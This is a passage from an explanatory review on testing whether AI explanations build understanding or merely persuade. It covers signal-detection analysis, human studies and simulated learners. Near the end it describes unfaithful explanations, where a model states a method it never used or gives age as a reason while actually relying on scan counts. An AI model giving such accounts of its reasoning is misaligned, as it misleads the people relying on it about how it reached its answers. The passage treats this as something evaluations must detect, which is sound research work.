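Some new studies still measure only how well people feel they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts explaining AI predictions, with and without a language model's commentary. On five-point scales, the commentary raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26. This is good evidence that people find such commentary useful. But the researchers didn't test what people had understood, and Chromik and colleagues' participants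 reported a similar gain in perceived understanding, then did badly when tested.

### What longer answers do to confidence

To measure persuasion, researchers need people to judge answers that are sometimes wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions along with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Many questions were too hard for participants to answer alone, so they had to rely mostly on the explanation.

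Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people's confidence in models' answers separated right answers from wrong ones. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models therefore had information about which of their answers were likely to be right, and their explanations conveyed little of it.

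In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied how long each explanation was and how sure it sounded. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest responses had about nine words and contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in the nine-word responses. But their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no difference.

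Both scores are low partly because the researchers varied the expressions of certainty without regard to whether the answer was right, so readers who trusted "I am sure" were often misled. This affected explanations of every length, so the comparison between lengths is still fair. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then looked only at responses where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. People separated right from wrong answers better with these than with the ordinary explanations. This analysis selected from existing data, so it is less convincing than a new experiment would be, but the idea is sensible. If a model sounds sure only when it is probably right, people who let its tone persuade them will make better judgments. They still won't have learned to evaluate the answers themselves,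 so they will do no better than before if the next model sounds sure of everything.

### Separating discrimination from bias

When people simply accept or reject an answer, two numbers from signal detection theory can separate good judgment from a general willingness to agree. Let H be the share of right answers that a reader accepts and F the share of wrong answers that she accepts. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

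c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

The formulas assume that the reader finds each answer plausible to some degree and accepts those above a threshold. Discrimination, d′, is how much more plausible she finds right answers than wrong ones, on average. It is zero if she can't tell them apart. Response bias, c, is where she sets that threshold. It is zero if she leans neither way and negative if she leans towards accepting.

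Suppose a reader accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones, so her d′ is 1 and her c is 0. After the AI starts adding confident explanations, she accepts 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Her d′ is still 1, so she is no better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but her c has fallen to −0.5 because the explanations have persuaded her to accept more of both. Someone who looked only at the right answers would see a rise of 15 points and could mistake it for better understanding.

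*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* provides data for the same calculation. Five groups of 25 high school graduates judged whether a language model had correctly answered eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were right, and participants earned a bonus for every correct judgment. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it.

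The paper reports how many of the right answers people accepted and how many of the answers they accepted were right. The rest of this table follows from these figures.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
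| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The paper concludes that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't support this. People distinguished the two about as well with traces as with two-sided arguments, and both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. Compared with the answer alone, traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only about 2. Another set of rates in the paper differs slightly and shows no rise for wrong answers.

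The paper is right that the groups had different biases. People who saw traces or one-sided arguments were more inclined to accept answers than people who saw only the answer, while people who saw both sides were about as inclined to accept them as the answer-only group. "Persuasive and perhaps informative" would be a better description of the traces.

Even that is uncertain, because the study was small. If we treat every judgment as independent, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.19, and the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of traces over the bare answer runs from about −0.1 to 0.9. The interval for two-sided arguments is nearly the same. The difference in bias between traces and two-sided arguments could also be due to chance. Since each person made eight judgments, the true uncertainty is probably greater.

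Whether a tendency to accept the AI's answers does harm depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the study, it was wrong half the time. Suppose instead that it were right on about 900 of 1,000 answers, and that people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study. People with traces would then judge about 729 answers correctly, and people with two-sided arguments about 663. But people with traces would also accept 55 of the 100 wrong answers, while people with two-sided arguments would accept 47. Two-sided arguments would be the better choice only where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. People might also change how readily they accept answers once they noticed that the AI was usually right.

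People's ratings of whether an explanation had helped them were less useful than either number. Based on the paper's figures, people who called a trace helpful had accepted about 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones, a d′ of only 0.2. When they called it unhelpful, they had accepted about 53% and 22%, a d′ of 0.8. A high rating was therefore mainly a sign that people agreed with the answer. This doesn't show that helpful traces made their judgment worse, since they may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

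### Making explanations more persuasive on purpose

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasive explanations were in an experiment with 320 people. Participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

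The accuracy of people's decisions didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. People followed the AI more often when they had a neutral explanation than when they had only the prediction. More persuasive wording didn't raise that rate further, and the extremely persuasive explanations seemed to have less influence than the neutral ones. Their exaggerated and manipulative language may have made them unconvincing.

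In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues looked separately at the AI's right and wrong predictions. Explanations increased how often people followed wrong predictions at least as much as how often they followed right ones. In signal detection terms, people became more biased towards accepting predictions, and possibly worse at telling right ones from wrong ones.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect such a change. When there are only two options, people who reject the AI's prediction pick the right answer only if the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and its explanations make people follow it 5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. Their overall accuracy would gain 3.5 points from the cases where the AI is right and lose 1.5 points from the cases where it is wrong. Pure persuasion would raise accuracy by 2 points, which a study with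 80 people per condition could easily miss. If the AI were right only 30% of the time, the same persuasion would lower accuracy by 2 points.

### Four weeks of corrected beliefs

In all these studies, people judged answers with the explanation in front of them. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, also tested what people could do afterwards. In each of three sessions over four weeks, 67 participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items without the chatbot.

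The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people of the right answer, using evidence from a web search. Accuracy on the discussed items rose by an average of 21 percentage points. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and people who started with the right one nearly always kept it. But the researchers had removed the six items that their system got wrong, so the chatbot always argued for the right answer, and people who believed everything it wrote would have done as well as people who weighed its evidence.

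Participants didn't get better at judging new items alone. By the fourth week, their accuracy on new items after the conversations was 15.3 points lower than in the first session. Tiredness may have caused some of this drop, since they had just had four conversations. Accuracy at the start of each session, which is a better measure of lasting skill, fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7.

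After the conversations, accuracy fell on fake items but hardly changed on real ones. If people had only become more inclined to call everything real, they would have done better on the real items. So they seem to have become worse at telling the two apart, as well as more inclined to say "real".

The study had no comparison group, so the fall doesn't establish that the conversations damaged anyone's judgment. Participants may simply have grown bored by the third session. Still, the study shows that people can change their minds about many particular claims without visibly improving on new ones, which is a good reason not to treat corrected beliefs as evidence of learning.

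Some people thought they had learned a lot. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 as starting out sceptical and growing more confident in the AI. By the fourth week, one of these participants said the AI had taught them to check whether several credible sites carried a story. The unassisted test could not have detected this useful habit if people couldn't look anything up while taking it. As with the calculator in the screening trial, what the test measures depends partly on which resources people are allowed to use.

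People may have learned more when the chatbot asked guiding questions. On fake items, these questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18) but higher accuracy afterwards (0.29). This fits the tutoring trials, which found that people learn more when they have to do some of the work. However, the researchers examined many conversation styles, and the correlation with later accuracy was only just significant, so it could easily be due to chance.

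### Tests that separate the two

One way to tell understanding from persuasion is to vary whether an explanation's answer is right and whether its method is sound. The screening problem could have these four explanations.

| | Sound method | Unsound method |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Nine of the 98 people who test positive are ill, so the chance is about 9% | The false-alarm rate is 9%, so the chance is 9% |
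| Wrong answer | The same method, but with a slip that gives 108 positives, so the chance is about 8% | The test detects 90% of cases, so the chance is 90% |

Researchers would randomly assign each person one of four explanations, which differ in whether they show a usable method and whether their answer is right. They would ask whether the person accepts the answer, then give them new problems to solve without help. If people merely go along with whatever they read, they will accept all four answers about equally often. If they learn the method, those who were shown a usable one will do better on the new problems, whether or not the answer they read was right. The faulty explanations in Kumar and colleagues' experiment still taught people something, so they were probably closest to the explanation with a usable method and a wrong answer.

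Faulty explanations of correct answers are the most important to test, because checking the AI's answer wouldn't reveal the error. Truss and colleagues describe earlier research in which incorrect explanations of correct advice led people to adopt flawed reasoning, which they kept using after they stopped working with the AI. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* uses a similar design outside AI, comparing scientifically correct videos with ones that contain misconceptions. Researchers who use faulty explanations should tell participants about the errors at the end of the study, or some may leave with a wrong method.

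Even if every explanation is correct, the new problems can include some where the stated conclusion no longer holds. Explanation B from the screening trial says that most positive results are false alarms. If a clinic gives the same test only to people with symptoms, half of whom have the disease, a positive result means about a 91% chance of illness. Someone who remembers only the conclusion will say that the result is probably a false alarm, while someone who understands the reason will notice that healthy people no longer far outnumber ill ones.

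Researchers can also present counterarguments. A reader might hear that the answer can't be 9%, because the test detects 90% of cases. This objection is mistaken, and she should keep her answer. She might instead hear that the patient's family history puts the risk before the test at 10%. This objection is relevant, and she should raise her answer to about 53%. A trial needs both kinds of objection to distinguish readers who understand from those who reject every objection or accept every one. Researchers can calculate d′ and c for objections as they do for answers.

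Testing people after a delay only partly separates understanding from persuasion, because people can remember a conclusion they were persuaded of as well as a method they learned. Rani and colleagues cite research by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and the reduction lasted. The effect disappeared when the AI tried to persuade people without giving evidence against the theory. So the facts mattered, but a lasting change of belief still doesn't show that people could evaluate a different theory. A delayed test should therefore include new cases as well as questions about what people still believe.

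All these tests measure what people can do with an explanation, and the philosopher Alison Hills similarly describes understanding in terms of related abilities. On her account, someone who understands why something is true can follow an explanation of it, give one in her own words and draw the conclusion from the reasons for it. She can also do this for a similar but not identical case. Someone who believes the answer is 9% because an expert told her may know the answer but doesn't yet understand why it is right.

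This account supports transfer tests, because handling similar cases is one of the abilities that make up understanding. It also explains why agreement isn't enough. A patient can reasonably accept a good doctor's conclusion without being able to work it out, so persuasion needn't be a bad thing. But if an explanation is meant to produce understanding, neither her acceptance of the conclusion nor her feeling that she understands shows that it succeeded. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that people often have understanding or the sense of understanding without the other, and that this may be true of scientists as well as ordinary people.

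### What a transfer score leaves out

People can do well on a transfer test after reading an explanation that is false about how the model reached its answer. Suppose a language model was trained on many textbooks containing the screening problem. It recalls the answer, about 9%, instead of working it out, then gives the count of 1,000 people as its explanation. The count is unfaithful because it played no part in producing the answer, but it is correct, and people who study it will solve new problems better.

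A faithful explanation would be that the model recognised a familiar problem and recalled the answer. Readers would not learn the arithmetic from this, but they would learn that the model might fail if the numbers changed. The count of 1,000 people wrongly suggests that the model would cope. The explanation that best teaches the task can therefore mislead readers about the system, so a high transfer score on the task is not evidence that the explanation is faithful.

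Readers can't tell whether an explanation is faithful to how a system works by judging how believable it is. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) cites Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between explanations that seem plausible to users and explanations that are faithful. Its study tested whether explanations in words helped people recognise the limits of a system that answers questions about images, and people had difficulty even in a simple case.

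Testing people on the system's behaviour is better, but they can still pass with a false account of how it works. Suppose the clinic's system gives higher risks to patients who have had more scans, but its explanations give age as the reason. Older patients have usually had more scans, so a doctor who believes the explanations will predict the system's output well for most patients, but she will be wrong about a young patient who has had many scans. To detect the false account, researchers have to include unusual patients, or change a patient's age and number of scans separately and see which one changes the output.

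Tests of the task have the same weakness. Someone could learn to solve screening problems by multiplying the disease's prevalence by ten. This rule works well for rare diseases when the detection and false-alarm rates are the same as in the original test.

| People who have the disease | Correct answer | Answer from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 5% |
| 0.8% | 7.5% | 8% |
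| 20% | 71.4% | 200% |

If an exam contained only the first three problems and accepted answers within one percentage point, a person using this rule would get full marks. That exam would test near transfer, because the three rare diseases are new problems, but it couldn't distinguish the rule from the right method. The last problem reveals the difference because the rule gives an impossible answer to it. Researchers should list the shortcuts that an explanation might suggest and include problems where each shortcut gives a clearly wrong answer.

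Bias can affect an unassisted score too. If 15 of the 20 headlines in a test are fake, someone who has learned only to distrust everything will score 75% by calling them all fake. An explanation that just made people suspicious would then seem to have taught them to spot fake headlines. Using equal numbers of real and fake headlines removes that advantage, and reporting d′ and c would show whether people had become better at telling the two apart or more inclined to answer "fake".

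Researchers should supplement a transfer score with other measurements. Experts should check whether the explanation's method is correct, especially if the test covers a narrow range of problems. If people will use the explanation to decide when to rely on the system, researchers also need to test the explanation's faithfulness directly, by changing inputs and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. They should also ask people how confident they are in each answer, since someone who gets half the problems wrong is in more danger if she thinks she got them all right.

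People who do well on their own may still defer to the AI when it disagrees with them. A doctor might work out a patient's risk correctly on an unassisted test but accept the system's wrong estimate during a busy clinic. To test for this, researchers have to let her use the system again after the unassisted test, include cases it gets wrong, and remeasure her discrimination and bias.

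## Can simulated learners stand in for people?

The screening trial needed about 1,540 people to compare two explanations with a bare answer. A team with 50 candidate explanations can't afford to test them all that way, so researchers have tried giving the test to a simulated learner, a program that stands in for the people. The program receives an explanation and then answers new items. It also answers the same items in a separate run without the explanation, and the difference becomes the explanation's score:

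simulated effect = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Unlike a person, a simulated learner can be given each explanation with no memory of the others, so researchers can test them all on the same learner, often for a few dollars. But its scores are useful only if the same explanations also help people. A program may improve for different reasons than a person would, or may be able to do the task without the explanation.

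### Training a predictor for each question

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed SimEvals, a method that uses ordinary machine-learning models as the simulated learners. They trained a separate model for each kind of explanation, using what a participant would see and the right answers to the questions the participant would face. They then measured each model's accuracy on cases it hadn't seen. High accuracy means the material contains enough information to answer the question.

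They tried three questions: what a classifier would output, whether its output would rise if a particular fact about the case increased, and whether it had learned from faulty data, in which the average age replaced the real ages of a tenth of the high earners. For the first, they compared the program with Hase and Bansal's students. For each of the other two, they recruited 80 people online, who answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions without it.

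The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to accuracy, based on the published scores. SHAP is a method for calculating Shapley values. A GAM, or generalised additive model, adds up a separate contribution from each fact, so people can see directly how much each fact contributed.

| Question | Explanation | Program's gain | People's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the output be? | LIME | +11.3 | +11.2 |
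| | Anchor | +5.0 | +5.1 |
| Will the output rise? | LIME | +39.4 | +20.8 |
| | SHAP | +4.6 | −7.2 |
| | GAM | +3.2 | −2.9 |
| Were the data faulty? | SHAP | +32.7 | +26.7 |
| | GAM | +32.7 | +23.7 |
| | LIME | +8.6 | +7.3 |

The program did well at picking out the explanations that helped people. For people, LIME was by far the best for predicting whether the output would rise and the worst for detecting faulty data, and the program's results had the same pattern.

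The program was worse at predicting how much people would gain. Its average gain was 17 points, while people's was 11. The close match in the top two rows is probably luck, because the human figures have margins of about 9 points on either side. With 32 training examples instead of 1,000, the program's gains in those rows would have been 16.1 and 9.8 points. The human figures there also appear to combine Hase and Bansal's forward and counterfactual tests, although the program did only the forward one.

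The results for SHAP suggest one reason people and programs can differ. A positive SHAP score means a fact raised the output, which doesn't imply that more of it would raise the output further. A person could easily assume it would, while a program trained on the right answers would learn not to. People given SHAP did worse than people given no explanation, though the difference could be due to chance.

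In the two new studies, both people and the program had an explanation of the case they were judging. Even perfect agreement would therefore have shown only that the program predicts how well people judge a case with its explanation in front of them, not how well they apply what they learned to new cases. Chen and colleagues recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to test on people and warn against drawing conclusions from small differences.

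### Asking a language model to read the explanations

A trained predictor needs a set of right answers for every new question. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model instead. The model reads a description of the classifier's task, sometimes with a general account of which concepts matter for each label. It then reads example cases with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with an explanation for each case, and predicts the outputs for new cases.

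ConSim gives no explanations for the new cases, so it is closer to a transfer test than SimEvals is. But the earlier explanations stay in the model's prompt while it answers, like notes a person is allowed to keep. In a study of people, this would still count as assisted performance on new problems.

Poché and colleagues used ConSim to compare ways of finding concepts inside text classifiers. These methods look for patterns in a classifier's internal numbers and describe each pattern by the words that activate it most. The team ran 24,560 combinations of methods, classifiers and prompts on GPT-4o-mini for about $7. Non-negative matrix factorisation ranked first, and two other methods ranked below giving no explanation. Two versions of Google's Gemini produced similar rankings.

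Agreement between language models doesn't establish that people would agree with them. Poché and colleagues cite work by De Bona and colleagues in which conclusions from simulated users tended to match those from human studies, but they write that there is "no actual proof" that people would rank these methods the same way. Their own results also give reason for caution, because explanations made no detectable difference to GPT-4o-mini's predictions when the labels had their real names, such as "surgeon", and helped only when the researchers replaced the names with "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on.

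### Solving the task instead of using the explanation

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché and a mostly new team repeated the comparison with newer language models and found broadly the same ranking of concept methods. They also added two other kinds of explanation, highlighted words and written rationales. In every test, the classifier was wrong on half the cases, so a language model that always chose the true label would score 50%.

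When the real names were showing, concept explanations generally raised the scores of three of the four language models by only one to three points, and rationales gave those models no reliable gain. The fourth model, the weakest, did worse with most explanations than without them.

The models seem to have been classifying the texts themselves. They scored above 70% on several datasets when given only the task and the label names, before seeing any of the classifier's outputs. To score 70%, a model has to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, so some of the same texts probably misled both. On film reviews, the models chose the true label more than 90% of the time, so they matched the classifier on only about half the cases.

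The quality of the explanation also made surprisingly little difference. One classifier labelled people as dentists, physicians or surgeons from short biographies. A good method explained "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while a poor one listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that label. The language model averaged 71.2% with either method. Telling the models to reproduce the classifier's output even when their own answers would differ generally lowered their scores.

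The explanations may have contained little the models could use, so these results don't prove that the models ignored them. But the clearest gains came on tasks the models couldn't easily do alone, such as telling anger from annoyance in online comments. This fits the idea that the models used explanations mainly when their own knowledge wasn't enough.

Hiding the labels' names was supposed to prevent the shortcut. To show how this can fail, the team wrote a deliberately useless explanation that gives each label's own name as its only concept. This explanation adds nothing when the names are visible, but it reveals that Class_0 means "surgeon" when they are hidden.

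Suppose a test uses 20 biographies and three hidden labels, and the classifier has labelled ten of the biographies correctly. Without examples or explanations, a model can only guess, so it matches about a third of the classifier's outputs. If an explanation shows which profession each label stands for, a model that recognises every profession matches all ten correct outputs and none of the errors, scoring 50%. The explanation has raised the score by about 17 points without revealing anything about how the classifier works or where it fails.

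In the experiment, the useless explanation scored 13.8 points higher than no explanation and 2.2 points higher than the best real method when the names were hidden. When the names were visible, it scored 0.2 points higher than no explanation. Removing the names from the explanations wouldn't solve this, because words such as "teeth" also reveal the label.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* recommends including a useless explanation like this one in any comparison where the labels are hidden. If a real method can't beat it, leaked names could account for the method's whole score. The paper also recommends choosing unfamiliar or difficult tasks and testing more cases that the classifier gets wrong, since knowing the right label doesn't help there. Researchers should use several language models, report each one's results, and repeat the runs enough times to show how large and reliable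 the differences are.

The paper's advice to favour more capable models is harder to follow, because such models can solve more tasks without the explanation, though they might also make better use of it. The experiments don't settle this, since they used models with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning.

### Why a capable model plays a beginner badly

Prior knowledge is an even bigger obstacle when researchers test whether an explanation teaches the task itself. Any current language model can solve the screening problem, so it would score close to 100% with or without explanation B. To measure a gain, researchers need a simulated learner that starts out making a beginner's mistakes.

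Telling a model to act like a beginner tends to fail because of what Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call the competence paradox. The model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so its expert knowledge still shapes what it writes. Its mistakes are often superficial changes to a correct solution, whereas a real pupil's mistakes may all come from one misunderstanding.

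For example, a pupil who thinks the detection rate is the answer will say 90% for the original screening problem and 80% for the disease with an 80% detection rate. A model playing that pupil might say 90% to the first problem but correctly answer 25% to the second. An explanation that corrected the misunderstanding would help the pupil a lot but not the model, which doesn't have the misunderstanding.

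Yuan and colleagues argue that developers should state what a simulated student knows, where its errors come from and how it changes with teaching. The simulated student should apply a misconception wherever it is relevant and perform at its assumed level everywhere else. They also distinguish simulating performance (giving the answers a student would give now) from simulating learning (changing as the student would). Estimating the effect of an explanation requires both.

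Language models are also poor judges of what people find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked more than 20 models to rate the difficulty of exam questions that real students had already taken. The average rank correlation between the models' ratings and the questions' actual difficulty was 0.28, and 0.13 for medical licensing questions. Telling a model to take the view of a weak, average or strong student changed its ratings inconsistently, although averaging the ratings across these roles raised the correlation to 0.35. The models agreed more with each other than with the students' results, which is a good reason not to treat the similar rankings ConSim got from three models as evidence about people.

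*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated pupils with real ones, using about 1,900 chats between pupils and human tutors on Eedi, the platform used in the LearnLM trial. At each point in a chat, a model predicted what the pupil would say next, and the researchers compared the prediction with what the pupil had written. When the pupil had made a mistake, they checked whether the prediction contained the same mistake.

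| Simulated pupil | Same mistake as the real pupil |
|---|---|
| Language model with instructions, a personality profile or an example chat | 1% to 3% |
| Smaller model trained on real chats | 5% to 8% |
| Language model given a summary of how this pupil behaved in this chat | 19% |

The models given only instructions answered correctly too often. They also wrote in a different style from real pupils, averaging about 11 words per reply in one version, compared with the pupils' four. The trained models wrote replies that were too short, at about two words, but matched the pupils better on most other measures.

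Nobody could predict every mistake, because the same pupil might answer differently on another day. Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the best possible score. A simulated class could still estimate an average effect without copying each pupil, as long as it made each kind of mistake about as often as real pupils do and responded to teaching in the same way. But a model that mostly gives right answers fails even this easier test, because an explanation can't improve an answer that is already right.

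Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, tried to remove a model's knowledge instead of telling the model to hide it. They retrained the model to prefer plausible wrong answers to some questions about Python programming. Its accuracy on other questions about the same topics fell from about 85% to below 50% at the strongest settings. The model then regained some of the lost accuracy when it was taught with either the original answers or explanations from another language model acting as a coach.

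Suppressing a model's knowledge gives it room to improve, which instructions alone often don't. But recovering suppressed knowledge may be quite different from learning something for the first time. A model with traces of the old knowledge could improve after reading a poor explanation that would confuse a real beginner.

### One simulator for each student

Training on real chats worked better than giving instructions, so a natural next step is to train on a single student's records. Most students leave too few records for this. In one collection of essays by people learning English, the typical learner had written three. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by training in two stages.

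The researchers first trained one model per subject on records from many students, so that it learned common mistakes and how answers change after guidance. They then trained a separate copy further on each student's own records. In chess, the first stage used 100,000 records from 100 players, and the second used 1,000 from each of 30 others. Performance fell when the researchers replaced the first-stage records with repeated records from one player.

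They scored each simulator on two things. For chess, the scores are

fidelity = share of positions where the simulator chooses the move the player actually made

responsiveness = share of the player's mistakes that the simulator replaces with the best move after reading a tutor's guidance

The scores for mathematics work the same way, with answers in place of moves. For English, fidelity compares the rate and types of errors in essays, and responsiveness measures how often the simulator makes the teacher's correction. The program Maia2 predicts human chess moves from a player's rating but can't read guidance.

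| Subject and simulator | Fidelity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, Maia2 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Chess, GPT-5.4 told to play the student | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Chess, StudentSim | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| English, GPT-5.4 told to play the student | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| English, StudentSim | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics, GPT-5.4 told to play the student | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics, StudentSim | 0.64 | 0.92 |

Predicting a particular player's move about half the time is impressive, since a position typically allows about 30 legal moves. But StudentSim's chess prompt included Maia2's list of likely moves, which GPT-5.4 didn't get, and Maia2 alone scores 0.45. In mathematics, where both systems had the same prompt, StudentSim's fidelity was only 0.03 higher than GPT-5.4's.

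A more serious problem for comparing explanations is that the responsiveness score rewards the simulator for reaching the correct answer, whether or not the real student would have reached it after the same guidance. In chess and mathematics, language models wrote the guidance after the students' work was recorded, so the records don't show how the students would have responded to it.

Suppose real players find the best move after 60% of good hints and 40% of poor ones. With equal numbers of good and poor hints, a simulator that copied these players perfectly would score 0.50. A simulator that always found the best move would get a perfect score, but its results would show no difference between good and poor hints. A high score shows that the simulator can follow guidance, but not that it learns as a student would.

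Yang and colleagues chose this target deliberately. They compare it to dynamic assessment, in which an examiner helps a learner and then scores her against a fixed standard. They also point out that collecting students' real responses to each piece of guidance would be expensive, and that a simulator used to train tutors has to reflect whether the guidance led where the tutor intended. These are reasonable grounds for measuring whether a simulator can follow guidance at all, but the score doesn't measure how much real students would benefit.

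The simulator also revises its answer to the same problem with the guidance still in view, so responsiveness doesn't measure transfer either. In the LearnLM trial, tutoring gave pupils an advantage on a repeated question, but most of it had disappeared by the next unit.

### What a substitute would have to show

A simulated learner could be useful even if it copied individual students badly, as long as it accurately predicted the effects of explanations. To check this, researchers would give people and the simulator the same explanations, with the same comparator and the same new problems. The gains below, in percentage points, are invented results from such a test of four explanations of the screening problem.

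| Explanation | People | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Counting, with reasons | 15 | 36 | 5 |
| Counting, without reasons | 9 | 24 | 8 |
| General advice about percentages | −2 | 2 | −1 |

Simulator Y has the right average, 6 points, but would lead the team to choose the recipe, which raises people's scores by only 2. Simulator X ranks the explanations correctly but exaggerates the gains. For these explanations, people's gain is 3 points less than half of X's score. If the same relationship held for other explanations, one that scored 4 on X would look helpful but lower people's scores by a point, and the team could correct for the exaggeration.

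To stand in for people, a simulator therefore has to match them on both the order and the size of the effects, for explanations that its developers didn't use to adjust it. Four explanations are too few to test this, because a simulator that ranked them at random would get the order right one time in 24.

A larger check would be expensive. Testing 20 explanations against one shared comparison group, with 410 people in each group, would require about 8,600 people, and chance would still often obscure differences of less than 5 points. The cost might be worthwhile if the simulator could then replace many later trials of the same kind.

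The result would apply only to people and conditions like those in the check. Worked examples help beginners and can hold back more advanced learners, so a simulator that is accurate for first-year students might be wrong about which explanation helps experienced doctors. A language model also has the whole explanation in its prompt, while a busy doctor may skip it or forget it over two weeks.

A review by Käser and Alexandron found that almost half of the simulated-learner studies from 2010 to 2019 had no formal validation (cited in Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025, *Simulating Students with Large Language Models*).

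Among the systems described here, SimEvals comes closest to meeting the standard. Across the eight gains in its table, the program's results correlate with people's at about 0.9. Even if the eight gains were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.56 to 0.98. They aren't independent, because explanations of the same question share a comparison group. No question had more than three explanations, and the program overestimated the largest gain by a factor of two.

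Language models have been worse at predicting how much explanations help people. In Hong and Roth's experiment, both language models gained many times more from the explanations than people did, so a team relying on either model would have expected a large benefit when people got almost none.

Mac Aodha and colleagues used a simulated learner to choose teaching images. It also led to a poor selection of Chinese characters, until the researchers based the selection on human judgments.

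## How can tests on people be run at scale and used in training?

No simulated learner has yet matched people in a large test, so a team that wants to know whether its explanations teach still has to test them on people. Testing two or three explanations this way is affordable, but testing 50 is expensive. Human testing is also too slow for training a model, which may need feedback on tens of thousands of conversations.

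### What a routine test costs

In the screening trial, for example, each group starts with 513 people and 410 finish. Everyone spends 30 minutes on the baseline and the explanation, and those who return two weeks later spend 20 minutes on the test. The team pays participants $12 an hour, and the recruitment service charges a fee equal to a third of that pay.

| Item | Cost per group |
|---|---|
| First session, 513 people at $6 | $3,078 |
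| Delayed test, 410 people at $4 | $1,640 |
| Recruitment fee | $1,573 |
| Total | $6,291 |

The three groups of the screening trial would cost about $19,000. Testing 50 explanations against one comparison group would take 51 groups and more than 26,000 people, and would cost about $321,000.

The team can reduce this cost by enlarging the comparison group. All 50 results depend on that group's score, so measuring it more precisely improves them all. The cheapest split makes the comparison group about seven times (the square root of 50) as large as each of the others. If 234 people finish with each explanation and 1,655 finish in the comparison group, each transfer effect is as precise as before, and the total falls to about $205,000. However, comparisons between two explanations become less precise, with a standard error about a third larger.

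A team that only wants to find a good explanation can test in two rounds. It might give each of the 50 explanations to 100 people, then retest the five that score highest at full size alongside a comparison group. That would cost about $114,000, though the first round might eliminate the best explanation by chance. The second round needs new people because the winners' first-round scores tend to be too high. Even if all 50 were equally good, chance would typically put the top one nearly 6 points above the average.

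### Experiments inside learning platforms

Users of learning platforms are already solving problems, and many return without being paid. ASSISTments, an online homework platform for mathematics, lets researchers run randomised comparisons within students' regular assignments. In the LearnLM trial on Eedi, the unassisted test was the first question of the next unit, which pupils would have answered anyway.

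Only a fraction of a platform's students produce useful results. Suppose 20,000 students reach a problem in a year. If 30% get it wrong and see an explanation, and 60% of those go on to the test question, the team has 3,600 results. With only one test question per student, detecting a rise in correct answers from 60% to 65% takes about 1,470 students per group, so the team can compare only two groups. It could compare more explanations by adding test questions or by combining results from many problems.

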